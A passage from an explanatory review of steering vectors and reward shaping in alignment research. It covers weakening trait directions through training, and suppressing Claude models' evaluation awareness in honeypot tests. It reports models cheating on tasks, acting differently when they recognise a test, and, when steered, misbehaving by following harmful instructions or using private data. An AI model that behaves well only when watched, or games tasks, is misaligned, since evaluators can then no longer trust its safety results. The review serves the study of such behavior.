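| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 12% |

A weight of two thirds would make the rewards equal and leave the probability at 50%, so the model would learn nothing about flattery. A larger weight trains it to flatter less than it originally did. Reversing the sign of the correction rewards a trait instead of penalizing it, so a developer could also make a model more playful.

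Bhalla and colleagues compare reward shaping with three other methods. Data filtering removes examples, or parts of examples, that teach an unwanted trait. The other two methods induce the trait during training. If a steering vector already makes the model flatter people, the model learns little flattery from the training data, so removing the vector afterward should remove the flattery too. *Inoculation prompting* uses a written instruction instead of a vector.

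They first tested the methods on traits they had planted. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the training data of Llama 3.1 8B to be, for example, cheerful, overconfident or full of goblins. On one set of test prompts, the resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but filtering individual tokens worked less well for traits spread over a whole answer.

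A more realistic test used Dolci, a public collection of preference data. Some of its preferred answers comply with harmful requests, and models trained on it refused such requests less often. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this in four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained in training. This is one of the stronger results in favor of using such interventions for alignment, because it concerns a real safety problem and includes larger models than most steering studies.

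The results were much weaker for sycophancy. Increasing the weight of the correction only brought sycophancy back to about its level before preference training, which was already high. A very large weight lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contains few clearly sycophantic answers outside one group of physics questions. For that group, the best method reduced sycophancy on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Of four narrow behaviors of this kind, they reliably reduced only one, inventing links to resources on sensitive topics.

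Adding playfulness was easy by comparison. Bhalla and colleagues built a vector for *playful* with the contrastive recipe and rewarded answers that scored highly along it. Each time they raised the weight, a judge found more playfulness, while accuracy on general tests fell roughly linearly. So a developer can turn an adjective into a training signal, at least for this trait. The result does not show that the method works equally well for the traits that matter most for safety, because this experiment added a trait, whereas the sycophancy experiment tried to remove one that the model already had.

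A correction can also spread to related behaviors. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis and tables too. Corrections based on SAE features were more precise but reduced the formatting less overall, perhaps because each feature covers only some uses of bold text. The spread is a minor inconvenience for formatting, but if a flattery score also responds to politeness, correcting for flattery could train a model to be rude.

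Bhalla and colleagues' most informative failure came when they tried to strengthen refusals by applying a refusal vector while the model learned from the preferred answers. After training, the same vector had less effect on the model. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weakened, though less so. They explain that the model has "an incentive to fight the intervention". This can happen without the model being aware of the steering, because training changes the weights in whatever way makes the target answers more likely, and one way to do that is to make the vector less effective.

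They had more success when they steered toward refusal on the rejected answers, some of which refuse harmful requests. The vector then accounted for the refusals that the model was being trained to avoid, so there was less pressure on the model to unlearn them. This also damaged the vector less. Using one direction for both training and monitoring is therefore risky, because training can degrade the direction that is supposed to check its result.

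Reward shaping might also lead to specification gaming. Bhalla and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of answers, which limits what the model can exploit. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for new answers it writes, so it could find answers that score well along a vector without showing the trait. A developer who uses trait directions as rewards should therefore evaluate the result with measures not used in training, including a direction built from different examples. The method would also have to work better than simply finding and deleting the bad examples. If the trait is already common before preference training, as sycophancy was here, the developer probably needs new data as well.

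### In evaluation, to hide the signs of a test

Many recent models can tell when they are being tested, which makes a good test score harder to interpret. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this *evaluation awareness* can affect behavior in either direction. A model may refuse a harmful request because it recognizes a safety test, or comply because the situation seems hypothetical. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use.

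Telling a model in its prompt that it is being tested can have a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). These are quick and tentative results from a single environment. Removing awareness with a prompt is harder, because a model that has recognized a test has little reason to believe a line denying it. Steering can try to suppress the recognition itself, so it has a clearer advantage over prompting in testing than in deployment.

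Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the best-known attempt. The tests included honeypots, invented situations in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself just before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in them, but in more than 80% of cases its output included a statement that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic then steered against 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One pair described the assistant as an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and as an AI "having a conversation with a user". The software applied each vector at every token. Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests, with these results:

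| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Misaligned actions, unsteered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | 0–9%, depending on the vector | at most a few percent | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered | about 11% | over 40% | – |

All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often in the honeypots, but only some of them led to misaligned actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behavior comes partly from recognizing tests and partly from real improvement, since even the most effective vectors left it no worse than Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 from the same training run was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

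To check whether any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave, Anthropic tested ten random SAE features at the same strength, and none produced a misaligned action. This is good evidence that disturbance alone doesn't explain the results for the chosen SAE features. The evidence is weaker for the vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not rescale them to the same length, so some may have disturbed the model more than the random features did. Anthropic also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effects without garbled text, and 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical vector.

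It is harder to determine what the vectors represent. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" might make a model less suspicious of everything, including a harmful request from a real user. Some results fit this explanation. In longer audits, in which another AI system played out scenarios with the model, suppressing awareness mainly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one case, the steered model used private data after stating that doing so violated the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector could combine test awareness with ethical behavior, but considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs and features do not refer to ethics.

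The method has since become part of Anthropic's safety testing. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an automated pipeline write the contrasting prompts for three concepts: being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, Anthropic used vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It steered at a tenth of the average activation length in the middle of the model, about the highest strength that kept the output normal. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Steering had small effects on deception and limited effects on power-seeking. The steered model still did better than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

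These experiments have influenced how researchers outside Anthropic see the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind opened a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 results as an example of useful interpretability work. Another talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the results as consistent with awareness suppressing misbehavior but notes that questions about causality remain.

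One way to settle such questions is to use a model whose behavior under test is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trains a model to add type hints, which are annotations in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, and it wrote code as it would in deployment. This shows that the method can recover hidden behavior. But the researchers trained in only one harmless habit, and a large model's natural awareness of tests may be more complicated and harder to suppress.

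A model might also notice the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reports evidence that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. During a safety test, noticing an unexplained change could itself suggest to the model that the situation is artificial. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments are somewhat reassuring, because even the random features made the model mention tests less often. But they can't rule out awareness that the model never put into words, and models that are better at introspection may react differently.

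Unspoken awareness of being tested is now a practical concern for evaluators. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that interpretability tools linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A steering experiment could provide an estimate, but its reliability would depend on the steering vectors.

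Current evidence best supports using these interventions in evaluation, because an answer damaged by steering harms no user in a test and evaluators can compare it with controls. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it misbehave and equally strong control vectors do not, the developer has good reason to investigate before release. A result of no change is less trustworthy, because the model may be safe or the vectors may have missed the awareness. To rely on that result, evaluators would need to show that the same vectors reveal hidden behavior in comparable models known to have it, and that the steered model's behavior matches what monitoring finds in real use.
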